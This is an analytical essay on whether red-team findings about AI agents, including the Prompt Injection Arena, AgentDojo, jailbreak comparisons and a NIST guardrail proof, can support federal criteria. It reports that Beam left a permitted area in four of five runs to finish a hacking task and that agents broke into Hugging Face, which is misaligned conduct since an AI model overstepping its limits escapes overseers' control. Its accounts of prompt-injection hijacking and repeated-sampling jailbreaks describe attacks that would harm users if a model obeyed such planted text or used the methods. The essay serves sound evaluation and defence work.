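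The limit applies only to attacks from the same source. If the team took its 300 emails from a public collection, it has learned how the assistant handles emails like those, but a criminal can write something quite different. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) faults earlier critics for not identifying which gaps in the evidence more data would close. More emails from the same collection would lower the limit, but they would not close this gap, because the limit still would not apply to other kinds of attack.

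NIST's statistical guidance for AI benchmarks makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across a broader population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). For the calendar assistant, the first would be how often it obeys these ten emails, and the second how often it obeys emails of this kind. The second is more uncertain because another ten emails might have worked more or less often. It still covers only similar emails, so it would not predict the effect of a new kind of attack.

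The 300 attempts must also be independent, and in practice they rarely are. Suppose the team wrote 30 emails and ran each ten times. If every email either always works or never does, the repeated runs add no information, and the team has only 30 results. The upper limit then rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent. For most emails, repeated runs add some information, so the right limit falls between the two.

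*Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that correlated attempts and differences between test cases make the usual confidence intervals less reliable. It also counts an attack that adapts over several rounds as one trial. A red teamer who spends 300 messages refining one attack has therefore run one trial, and its failure is very little evidence that the assistant is secure.

The Arena's published intervals look too narrow because they appear to treat every attempt as independent. In scenarios where agents used tools such as email, the attack success rate was 4.82 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 4.68 to 4.96 percent. That is about the width the standard formula gives for 90,000 independent attempts. But the 50 most active participants accounted for most of the activity, and one person contributed all 63 of the nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios.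 If that person had not taken part, the rate could easily have fallen outside the interval.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates, and begin with the example of a medical trial. Suppose 65 percent of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40 percent on the standard treatment. Doctors use the two percentages to estimate survival among future patients. If they had instead compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment, the comparison would be meaningless, and enrolling more patients would not fix it.

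An attack success rate is also an estimate, but red teams often do not say what quantity it estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues want them to define that quantity with a probabilistic threat model, which specifies what counts as a success, how often attackers pursue each goal, and the conditions they work under, such as their knowledge and resources. The team must also say how it combines several attempts at the same goal. For the calendar test, the quantity might be the chance that one email from an attacker who cannot see the assistant's replies adds an entry the user did not request.

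Chouldechova and colleagues present two conditions that are together sufficient for two rates to be comparable. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each test accurately measure its quantity. They develop these conditions for jailbreaks but argue that the same reasoning applies to other kinds of red-teaming.

One of their examples is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The researchers who proposed the new method reported a success rate of 89 percent, against 31 percent for its rival. But they generated 392 replies to each harmful request with the new method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. They generated only one reply per request with the rival method.

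An attack that rarely succeeds on a single try can be likely to succeed at least once over many tries. If each try has a 1 percent chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. With 392 tries, it is about 98 percent. Two reports could therefore give success rates of 1 percent and 39 percent for the same attack on the same assistant.

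Chouldechova and colleagues tested how repeating harmful requests affects their success on two sizes of Llama 2. They collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings that control how the model chooses its words. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20 percent, except at the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the replies became more random.

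The success rate on a single try can differ from the rate over many tries because an average doesn't show how the successes are distributed across requests. Imagine an assistant that always obeys the same 20 of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the other 80. A second assistant has a 20 percent chance of obeying each request every time it is asked. Attacks on either assistant succeed 20 percent of the time on a single try. After 50 tries at each request, the first assistant has still obeyed only 20 of them, while the second has obeyed practically every request at least once.

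The 2025 hijacking study shows signs of the same unevenness. Its attack success rate rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25. If every attack had worked 57 percent of the time, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to nearly 100 percent. Some attacks must therefore have had little or no chance of working, however often the staff repeated them. A buyer could not learn from a single average whether repeated attempts help the attacker.

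Repetition can also make a sophisticated attack look better than it is. In a large published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best one succeeded on 88 percent of requests to a Llama 2 model, with about 50 tries at each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the model the same 160 requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each with its output set to be very random, and succeeded on 83 percent. They used a different judge, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But most of the other methods had scored below 60 percent on that model, so the comparison was misleading about how much skill an attacker needs.

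A limit of 10 percent would therefore mean little without a specified number of tries. Choosing between 25 and 1,000 tries requires a judgment about real attackers that the test data cannot provide.

### Errors by the judge

A test can measure even a well-defined quantity badly, for example because its test cases are poorly chosen. The comparison of 17 methods included ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly have broken the rules for one request, been borderline for seven, and been clearly acceptable for two. A model that helpfully answered those two would have looked less safe.

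Judges make mistakes in both directions, and at low rates false alarms can outnumber real successes. The expected result is:

measured rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose 2 percent of attacks succeed, and the judge catches 90 percent of the successes but wrongly counts 3 percent of the failures as successes. In 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed, and the judge catches 18 of them. It also counts about 29 of the 980 failures as successes. The reported success rate is therefore 4.7 percent, more than twice the true rate, and over 60 percent of the reported successes are false.

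With this judge, an assistant that nobody could hijack would still have a measured attack success rate of 3 percent. If attacks succeeded half the time, the measured rate would be 46.5 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. Judge errors therefore matter most for the most secure systems, which are the ones a strict limit is meant to identify.

A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct for them. Here it would subtract 3 percentage points from 4.7 percent and divide by 0.87, which gives the true rate of 2 percent. But if the judge wrongly counts 2 percent of failed attacks as successes, the corrected rate should be 3.1 percent, and if the figure is 4 percent, it should be 0.9 percent. To find out which rate is right, the team needs people to check a large sample of the failed attacks, not just the attacks that the judge counted as successes.

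A judge's error rates can differ from one product to the next, so using the same judge for every product does not guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose a second assistant also has a true rate of 2 percent but words its refusals more clearly, so the judge wrongly flags only 1 percent of the failed attacks against it. The second assistant would score 2.8 percent and pass under a 4 percent limit, while the first would fail, although they are equally secure.

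Chouldechova and colleagues show that such differences occur in practice. In one study they cite, a judge based on fixed rules gave an attack success rate of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet, so the choice of judge determined which model looked safer. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that red teams report the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

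This problem is much smaller when a program can check an action directly, as with the Blue Elephant entry. A criterion about unauthorised file transfers could use a similar program.

### Several rates from one competition

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena produced 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, a rate of 3.2 percent. But participants could see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attacks, of which 12.8 percent succeeded.

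Both figures have flaws. Participants tended to submit the attacks that looked promising, which raises the rate for submissions. The rate for all attempts counts unsubmitted attacks as failures, although no judge scored them and a few may have worked. That rate also depends on how many rough drafts people tried, so a contest with more beginners would probably make the same models look safer.

Selecting the attacks afterwards changes the success rate much more. In Gray Swan's earlier contest, about 3 percent of attempts succeeded. On the benchmark the organisers made from the entries, the rate was near 100 percent for every agent tested, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*.

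The gap between two models also depends on the definition. Dziemian and colleagues report enough detail to compare the Arena's most vulnerable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its most robust, Claude Opus 4.5, in four ways.

| What the rate counts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that led to a judged success | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Harmful actions, whether or not the agent concealed them | about 16% | 1–3% |
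| Scored scenarios with at least one success | 100% | 35% |
| Selected successful attacks that worked when rerun | 45% | 2.5% |

Gemini did worse in every row, but it was about 17 times as vulnerable by the first measure and less than 3 times by the third. A buyer could conclude with some confidence that Gemini is the more vulnerable of the two models. The size of the gap is much less certain, and officials would need it to decide how much extra to pay for the safer model.

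The organisers also tested the models under unequal conditions. They switched off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, so that models without this feature would not be at a disadvantage, but they left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. When they later reran the selected attacks on Kimi K2, 30 percent worked with reasoning on and 35 percent with it off. The setting made a modest difference for Kimi K2, but nobody knows how much it affected the other models.

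Attack effort was also uneven. Participants made 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.1 was added only for the last part of the contest. Three models, including DeepSeek V3.1, cannot process images, so they were not tested in the scenarios where agents operated a computer through its screen. The attack success rate against Gemini in those scenarios was 16.2 percent, nearly double the rate with other tools, so its overall rate includes hard scenarios that DeepSeek's does not.

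The organisers reply that most models faced a similar number of attackers, and they found no clear link between that number and the attack success rate against a model. This supports the broad ranking of the models, especially where the gaps are wide. But Qwen3 VL 235B and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did worse than Gemini when the organisers reran the selected attacks, so even last place depended on the test.

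### How results age

A product's attack success rate can rise even if the product doesn't change, because attackers learn. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers retested published defences with adaptive attacks. One defence against hijacking had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96 percent of the time. The paper concludes that nobody should consider a defence robust if its designers tested it only against a fixed set of attacks.

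Image-recognition researchers had reached the same view years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. A strong defence should also withstand future attacks within the threat model. If the developer changes the defence after the test, the attacker should get to attack it again.

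*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes fixed attacks as valuable for a baseline measure of vulnerability, but warns that they miss how a resourceful attacker would adapt. A product that fails against an attack from an old public collection certainly has a problem. If it resists the whole collection, the developer may have made it more secure or may only have trained it on those attacks.

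Chouldechova and colleagues point out that training a system on a benchmark also undermines comparisons over time. If a developer trains the second version of a system on a benchmark, the two versions' scores on it do not measure the same thing.

The Arena's organisers reran their selected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been part of the contest. Only 16 percent worked, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests progress, but the contestants wrote all of these attacks without having tried to beat the newer model.

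Once a developer fixes a weakness, the attack that exposed it is less informative about that product, although it still shows other developers what to look for. Failed attacks become weaker evidence of safety as new techniques appear, even if the product has not changed. Held-out tests and expiry dates for results could reduce these problems, but they would not make a score from March a reliable guide to attacks invented in September.

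### NIST's proof of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that "a fixed set of guardrails" cannot be universally robust against adaptive hostile prompts. Guardrails are the rules, filters and other controls that stop a model from doing what its owner forbids. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, wrote the proof, which the peer-reviewed journal IEEE Security & Privacy published in May. It is one scientist's research and does not set a federal standard.

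In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, an earlier manuscript of the article, Vassilev (2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no consistent finite set of rules can prove every true statement of arithmetic. Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of the shortest computer program that can print a given text.

Only finitely many programs have up to n bits, and each prints at most one text. If there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement "no program of up to n bits prints this prompt" is therefore true for most of them. Suppose a checker could verify that statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all prompts and proofs and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The length of this program hardly grows as n increases, so for a large enough n it is shorter than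 n bits. Yet it prints a prompt that supposedly no such program can print. Because of this contradiction, the checker can never verify the statement for such an n, even for prompts where it is true.

The proof in Vassilev's manuscript shows that there are some truths about prompts that no checker can establish. But those truths concern how long a program must be to print a prompt, which a guardrail does not need to know to decide whether to block it. The manuscript defines the forbidden prompts in the proof as those that the policy already blocks. Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy, but the theorem as stated in the manuscript does not show this.

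A guardrail that refuses every message is a counterexample to the claim that every guardrail can fail. The assistant would be useless, but no hostile prompt could get past the guardrail. The claim therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the assistant must answer a wide range of ordinary requests, and the theorem includes none. A hostile prompt also cannot make an assistant do something it has no means of doing, such as sending an email when it has no access to email.

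Vassilev also offers a version of the argument for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle someone could list every dangerous one. But Vassilev rightly notes that there are far too many possible prompts to test them all. This is a strong practical reason to expect gaps in testing, and it does not depend on Gödel.

NIST's broader conclusion is still believable for general-purpose assistants, because red-teaming evidence supports it. Participants hijacked every model in the Arena, and adaptive attacks defeated defences that had excellent published scores. These results give officials good reason to expect that every future assistant will be vulnerable, though they cannot prove it.

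Even if Vassilev's conclusion is entirely correct, it doesn't tell us how often attacks succeed or how long an attacker would need. Two assistants could both be vulnerable to some prompt, even if one fails within a minute and the other withstands a skilled team for a year. Vassilev points out that his proof provides no method for finding such prompts, so developers can still make attacks harder.

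His advice is to keep red teams searching for new attacks, update the guardrails as they find them, and limit the harm when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks take more resources than attackers have. This counts against a criterion that requires complete immunity or lets a product keep its certificate indefinitely after one test. It is compatible with a criterion that limits the attack success rate or requires a product to withstand a stated amount of effort by attackers.

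### Deciding with imperfect measures

NIST's own testing centre has published what it calls an initial selection of open questions about AI measurement. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. They ask how evaluators can establish construct validity and how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards. They also ask how to tell worst-case from average performance, when an AI model makes a reliable judge, and how to compare several models when the results are uncertain.

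Supporters of setting criteria soon could argue that officials routinely use imperfect measures. Agencies are already buying AI assistants, and if they ignore attack success rates, they will have to rely on weaker evidence, such as vendors' assurances. A rate that may be wrong by a factor of two can still distinguish a product that attackers beat half the time from one they beat once in a thousand tries.

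The reply is convincing for warnings, since these don't need a rate. It also holds for most recommendations of a test method. A developer that runs the same test before and after a change, with the same judge and the same number of tries, avoids many of the problems of comparing different companies' products. The judge's errors will often be similar both times. The comparison is not valid if the developer trained the new version on the test, so the developer also needs some attacks that it did not use in training.

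For reused attacks the reply holds in one direction, since an old email that still works is informative but a clean result proves little.

A numerical limit is harder to defend. In a test of 50 runs against the 10 percent limit, even on the generous assumption that the runs are independent, the team could show with 95 percent confidence that an assistant is under the limit only if there was at most one success. It could show that the assistant is over the limit only if there were at least ten. Any result from two to nine successes, including the university's six, is inconclusive. The outcome would then depend on whether the vendor has to prove that its product complies or the agency has to prove that it does not.

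A larger test would shrink this uncertain range, so an agency could reasonably use a limit to exclude products far worse than the rest. It would have less reason to reject a product with a rate of 11 percent in favour of one at 9 percent, because a different judge or a more determined attacker could reverse the order. It might then do better to compare the products on price and the harm a successful attack could do.

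Red-teaming can prove that a system violates a requirement, but not that it complies. If a contract requires that an assistant never send a file outside the company without asking, a single run in which it does so proves a breach, but even 300 failed attempts to cause one do not prove compliance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* treats such a test as one source of evidence, which a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) would combine with others. For example, the contracting agency could ask the vendor to show that a separate program blocks every outgoing file until the user approves it, and then have the red team attack that program.

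## Whether criteria follow the best-known methods

An agency that wants to test assistants for hijacking can only choose a test that its staff know about. Someone who distrusts federal reliance on outside red-teaming could therefore worry that a test's fame will shape criteria more than evidence does. A team might publish a test with code that anyone can run, and other researchers might use it in their papers. Developers would report their scores on it, and officials would cite it. The agency might then write it into a criterion, and developers would train their models to pass. Models would do well on the famous test, while weaknesses without a convenient test would get little attention.

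### From published code to a criterion

AgentDojo's code is public, and other teams have already tested their defences on it. Dziemian and colleagues compare the Arena with eight earlier public benchmarks for AI agents, six of which include indirect prompt injection. By their count, none of the eight covers agents that write code. Before the Arena's organisers released their test, a standards body looking for a ready-made one would have found several for an assistant that reads email but none for a coding agent.

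Developers report scores too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the American start-up Reflection AI, includes a test adapted from AgentDojo. Reflection AI kept the original tasks, scoring programs and default attack but ran them in its own agent software. Beam, its open-weight model, followed the planted instruction in 3.1 percent of 949 runs. Adding a short standing instruction to ignore commands in retrieved material cut the rate to 0.3 percent. With that instruction in place, six of the eleven models compared had a rate of zero, so the test could no longer be used to rank those six.

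All 949 runs used the same template for the hostile message, and Reflection AI warns that the results do not measure robustness to attackers who adapt. Its report also describes a harder test, in which an automated attacker called Shade made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Single attempts at hijacking seldom worked, but in the four areas of testing that included hijacking, Shade found a successful attack in most scenarios.

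Shade belongs to Gray Swan, which trained it partly on techniques from its own contests. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's organisers planned quarterly rounds, and Reflection AI lists six between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection AI also co-sponsors a new Gray Swan bug bounty on prompt injection, which includes Beam. Contestants' techniques can therefore reach a developer's tests without any official choosing them.

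In January 2026, CAISI asked for public comments on the security of AI agents. The request, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), cites the 2025 hijacking study, which extended AgentDojo.

No federal criterion names AgentDojo or the Arena, so it is still conjecture that one will. There is some demand for a criterion that names a test. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review of more than 80 comments on the request, written for the think tank Technology Policy Institute, reports that Google called for shared benchmarks for agents.

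Developers could train on a famous test even if no criterion named it, and those that took part in the Arena already have the attacks on their own models. On Reflection AI's version of AgentDojo, DeepSeek V4 Flash obeyed the hostile message 17.9 percent of the time, and the newer V4.1 Flash never did. The scores alone cannot show whether DeepSeek trained V4.1 Flash on similar messages or made it more secure in general.

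### An inherited threshold

Researchers who reuse a test method can also carry over its small choices. For the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues kept the AI judge's threshold of 7 out of 10 from earlier contests, where they had found it balanced sensitivity against missed successes.

The Arena's threshold of 7 is documented as carried over from older scenarios, but the effect of reusing it is not documented. It may suit the new scenarios as well as the old ones. Other tests use different thresholds. When Reflection AI tested how its model handles malicious users, it counted a harm score of 5 out of 10 as a failure. If a federal limit copied the Arena's success rates, it would also adopt the threshold of 7, and officials might never discuss whether that was the right number.

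Checking would not be expensive. Reflection AI tested a different AI judge, which classified refusals, by having three people label each of 600 answers. The judge agreed with the majority 91.5 percent of the time. Labeling a similar sample from the Arena would show how many successes depend on the choice of 7.

### What officials asked about

Officials also narrow what they see by choosing what to ask about. CAISI's request covered agents that can make lasting changes outside their own system. CAISI did not seek material on chatbots, the security of generative AI in general, or criminals' use of agents for cyberattacks, unless it bore directly on the security of agents. A small centre has to limit its questions, but it cannot learn from the replies whether hijacked agents are a bigger problem than, for example, chatbots that give dangerous advice.

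The request also gave indirect prompt injection as an example of a risk. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that respondents broadly agreed it was the top threat. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the request had suggested the answer. It is still some evidence, because many respondents build or defend agents for a living, and the centre's own tests had shown that the threat was real.

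Most respondents were companies or trade associations. Wallsten and Oh Lam list filings from roughly 70 organisations, about five of them university groups. Gray Swan is not on the list, so there is no sign that it used the request to promote its contests.

In May the centre published its own account, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that ordinary cybersecurity practices need adapting. Three of its five authors, Maia Hamin, Neil Perry and Benjamin Edelman, had also co-written the Arena paper. That experience probably qualified them well to judge the comments, but nothing suggests that they knew rival methods as well as the one they had worked on.

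Besides hijacking, the centre asked about models that nobody has tampered with but that pursue the wrong goal and cause a security problem by themselves. AgentDojo does not test for this, so the centre was not asking only about risks that had a popular benchmark.

### Why a method spreads

A test can become common because it is better than its rivals or easier to run and score, not just because it is well known. A program can check whether an agent forwarded a file, but it can't easily check whether an assistant's advice made its user worse off over several months. A company may also promote a test because it sells related services.

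These explanations are hard to separate. AgentDojo is well known, easy to score and free to use, and it was good enough for government staff to build on. Those staff repaired it and added new attacks, which is some evidence that they did not rely only on its reputation. Isolating the effect of fame would require comparing tests of similar quality and convenience that got different amounts of publicity, and no well-known study has done this for AI security.

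Commercial promotion is easier to find in proposals for particular designs than in red-teaming. Many respondents want each agent to have a verifiable digital identity, and several promote their own approach to providing one. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST chooses will become the default. They argue that making the standard voluntary would not help much, because courts may treat it as the measure of reasonable care and insurers may require it. They do not think any one firm can currently dictate the result, because the respondents work on many different parts of an agent.

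If NIST named one company's benchmark, developers would have to build their products around its scenarios, and that company would have a lasting advantage. This is an inference from how standards generally work, as no AI benchmark has yet had that status.

### A coverage test

Anyone can check part of the worry against NIST's own list of attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies known attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. Its index has 13 distinct entries for generative AI, which fall roughly into five groups.

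The table shows whether anyone can download a test for at least part of each group, and whether NIST's testing centre covered the group in the 2025 hijacking study, the DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 evaluations or its work on the Arena. It also shows whether anyone has carried out such an attack on a product in real use.

| Group (number of index entries) | Public test | Tested by the centre | Example on a real product |
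|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in material the AI reads (4) | AgentDojo | Yes | A researcher extracted personal data through Microsoft Copilot, 2024 |
| Hostile prompts from the user, including jailbreaks (1) | JailbreakBench | Yes | Hackers jailbroke Claude for an espionage campaign, 2025 |
| Poisoned training data or models (5) | TrojAI | No | Users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post abuse, 2016 |
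| Extraction of the developer's hidden instructions (1) | Raccoon | No | A student revealed Bing Chat's instructions, 2023 |
| Extraction of training data and other private information (2) | Google's extraction benchmark | No | Researchers recovered training text from ChatGPT, 2023 |

Every group has a public test, so the availability of code does not explain why the centre covered only two. Its mandate and the likely harm explain part of the pattern, since a developer's hidden instructions are mainly a trade secret and leaking them seldom endangers national security. The gap on poisoning is harder to explain, because the centre is supposed to look for backdoors in foreign models. One reason may be that testers who cannot inspect the training data have little idea where to look. The centre may also have unpublished results.

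NIST as a whole has not neglected backdoors. It ran the tests for TrojAI, a research programme of the intelligence agencies in which teams tried to tell sabotaged models from clean ones. The government paid for the test and made the data public, which is a counterexample to the idea that federal testers only follow trends in outside research.

Three of the five examples in the last column are demonstrations by researchers or a student, so a reader who counts only attacks by criminals or vandals would need other examples for those rows. Records of incidents are also incomplete. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told the centre that existing federal definitions of an incident do not fit an agent that causes harm while using access its owner gave it.

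The list partly reflects what researchers have chosen to publish. NIST described the first edition as a survey of the literature, and for the 2025 edition Vassilev and colleagues also drew on their own research and conversations with experts. An attack that nobody in the field has noticed will be missing from the list. The taxonomy also leaves out failures without an attacker, so it does not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. NIST's web page for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) lists an error on the page where the index begins, so it would help anyone repeating the exercise to check for corrections first.

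### Long conversations and other gaps

A group marked in the table may also be only partly covered. The Arena, for example, allowed only single-turn attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe multi-turn attacks on chatbots, so NIST knows about them.

Reflection AI's malicious-user tests suggest that the omission could matter a great deal. In one test, the model received a fixed history that ended at a decision, and the testers checked whether it took the harmful step. Eight of the thirteen models never did, so a criterion based on this test would have passed them. In another test, an AI played a user who pressed the model towards a harmful goal for up to 15 turns, and the same eight models complied 4.4 to 37 percent of the time. The two tests used different scenarios and scoring rules, so the length of the conversation may explain only part of the difference.

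Less evidence is available for languages other than English. To test whether Beam refuses too many ordinary requests, Reflection AI used 100,000 real prompts, all in English and without follow-up messages. That sample doesn't measure how Beam treats speakers of other languages, nor does it show that attacks in those languages work better.

Slow harms are missing partly by design. A success in the Arena is an action the agent takes in one turn, and the 2026 request left out ordinary chatbots, which people may consult for months. The Future of Life Institute tried to widen the discussion in its *NIST RFI Response*, which covers incidents with real agents and society's ability to withstand them. A non-profit can raise such a subject in a comment but cannot give officials a finished test for it.

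### Scrutiny, comparison and public comment

Less worried readers can reply that well-known methods get the most scrutiny. This is true of AgentDojo, and an obscure test with the same faults might have kept them for years. But scrutiny usually corrects what a test contains and is less reliable at revealing what it omits. The staff who added new risks to AgentDojo corrected its contents and found omissions, but they were still working on agent hijacking.

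A second reply is that officials need shared tests to compare products. A purchasing agency could hardly rank ten vendors using ten different red-team reports. But developers often alter a shared test. Reflection AI ran its version of AgentDojo in its own software and says that the scores are not directly comparable with public AgentDojo results. To make scores comparable, a criterion would have to specify the software, the attacks and the number of tries, but a more tightly specified test is easier for developers to train for.

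Public comment can, in principle, correct omissions. Vassilev and colleagues call the comments on their draft essential to improving it. In a presentation on the taxonomy, Vassilev describes it as "maintained annually" and asks for the latest attacks and defences, but his slides list editions only for 2023 and 2025. That pace is slow when developers replace their models every few months.

A red team also cannot safely use public comment to describe a dangerous attack that has no fix. NIST posts every relevant comment on a public website without redaction, and it warned respondents not to include anything they wanted to keep private. The attacks that officials learn about through public comment will therefore tend to be well known already.

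### How to find out

If the worry is right, naming a test in a criterion should make the test's scores less informative. Researchers could check this by measuring how often the test's published attacks, and fresh attacks of the same kind, succeed against each model before and after the criterion takes effect. If the success rate fell sharply for published attacks but changed little for fresh ones, that would mean developers had prepared for the published attacks specifically. A similar fall in both rates would count against the worry. The 2025 hijacking study found that new attacks succeeded far more often than published ones, but this does not settle the matter, because no criterion had yet given developers a reason to prepare.

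The October 2026 practices, which cover agents that act on their own, came out three months after the Hugging Face break-in. The timing suggests that incidents can influence guidance at least as much as popular benchmarks do, though the agencies may have begun work before the break-in.

Gray Swan also has a benchmark for agents that break rules to finish a task. When Beam could complete a hacking exercise only by leaving the permitted area, it did so in four of five runs. If a future criterion on control incidents covered only the situations in this benchmark, that would be good evidence for the worry that criteria follow the best-known methods. The worry would be much weaker if officials instead started with the incidents that companies have recorded and then looked for tests to match.

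## How a finding could become a criterion

Suppose an AI office assistant has forwarded a confidential file because an email contained instructions to do so, and officials want a criterion that would prevent this from happening again. They collect the outside research on this kind of hijacking and must decide which findings to use and for what. Officials would be justified in relying on a finding that met seven conditions, though it would need to meet fewer of them to support a warning than to support a pass mark.

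### The seven conditions

The red team should first state what it claims and which attacker it has in mind. The university in the calendar test can claim that someone who controls one email can sometimes make this assistant add an entry, but not that the assistant is unsafe in general. Real red teams have often been vaguer. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) summarises an analysis of six exercises in the technology industry, some of which had threat models as broad as risks to national security. The organisers apparently wanted testers to explore widely, but a vague brief can also lead testers to explore whatever is easiest. IAPS (2024), a think tank, asked NIST for guidance on threat modelling to help red teams set priorities.

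Someone outside the team should then repeat the work. If the finding is to support a warning, it is enough for an outsider to see the attack succeed once. If it is to support a test method, a second team needs to get similar results by following the written procedure. If it is to support a numerical limit, the second team should write its own attack emails, because reusing the original ones would repeat any bias in how the first team chose them.

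The more the team claims, the more it must disclose. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. If researchers publish their prompts, code and scoring rules, readers can treat the claim like any other experimental result. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors can examine the material, and the claim has strong but qualified support. If the researchers can't show the material even in confidence, they may mention the claim only as context, and may not use it to conclude that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

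Researchers would also have to list each safety claim with its scope, the evidence needed to check it and the tier they want. Reviewers could challenge the tier, so a team could not call its data too dangerous to show just to avoid scrutiny. NIST could use the same tiers. Showing the university's emails only to NIST staff and one outside reviewer would be ample for a warning. It might also be enough for a limit, provided the reviewer saw all the data and a vendor that failed it could ask a neutral expert to examine the attacks.

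The team also needs to know how often its judge is wrong. A person can check the one success behind a warning, but for a limit, people must label a sample of successes and failures for each product.

If officials want to use the attacks, a rate or a verdict, developers must not have seen the tests in advance. A warning doesn't have this requirement, since an attack that works on a model is still a problem even if the developer has seen it before.

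Open comment matters most when other people will have to comply with the result. A vendor may point out that a requirement would break a useful feature, or a hospital may say that the requirement ignores the harm hospital staff worry about most. But NIST shouldn't delay a warning about a current weakness for a 60-day comment period, and can take comments after issuing it.

Finally, a criterion should rely on a finding only for a limited time. A warning can stand until developers fix the weakness, but a verdict should expire on a fixed date or when the developer changes the model, whichever comes first.

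| Condition | Notice | Method | Material | Number | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and threat model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second team | Confirms one success | Gets similar results from the same procedure | Confirms that the attacks still work | Gets a similar rate with new attacks | Spot-checks the same version |
| Disclosure | To one trusted reviewer | Procedure public | Attacks to officials and reviewers | All data to reviewers | Vendor can contest the result |
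| Validated judge | Success checked by hand | Error rates known | Error rates known | Error rates known for each product | Error rates known for this product |
| Unseen tests | No | No | Some attacks held back | Yes | Yes |
| Open comment | Afterwards | Yes | On how the team chose the attacks | Yes | On the rules, before testing |
| Expiry | When developers fix the weakness | Periodic review | Fixed date | Fixed date | Fixed date or any change to the model |

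An agency could reasonably be stricter than this about a particular use. Demanding all seven conditions for every use would be a mistake, because officials would then have to ignore a demonstrated attack until someone had measured its success rate.

### What NIST has drafted

NIST has recently drafted several documents that could help meet these conditions, but none appears to set out practices for red-teaming. The closest to a testing manual is AI 800-2, which the testing centre, then called CAISI, published for comment in January 2026. It covers how to define an objective, choose and run a benchmark, and report the result. The centre limits the draft to automated benchmarks and says in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that it expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

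A fixed set of hostile emails is a benchmark, so advice on benchmarks applies to it. A guide to red-teaming would also have to specify how skilled the attackers should be, how long they should keep trying and what they may learn from each failure.

Other governments have also started with automated evaluations. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, including the American institute, completed its first best-practice guide in July. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers only automated evaluations.

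In August 2026 NIST published AI 200-2, the "TEVV-Athlon" framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). An organisation works through four stages to design its own assessment, in which "events" produce data on whatever it wants to measure. A red-teaming exercise could presumably be one of those events, though NIST's announcement, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), does not mention red-teaming. This flexibility suits a company examining its own assistant, but a purchasing agency would have to fix one design for every vendor before it could compare their results.

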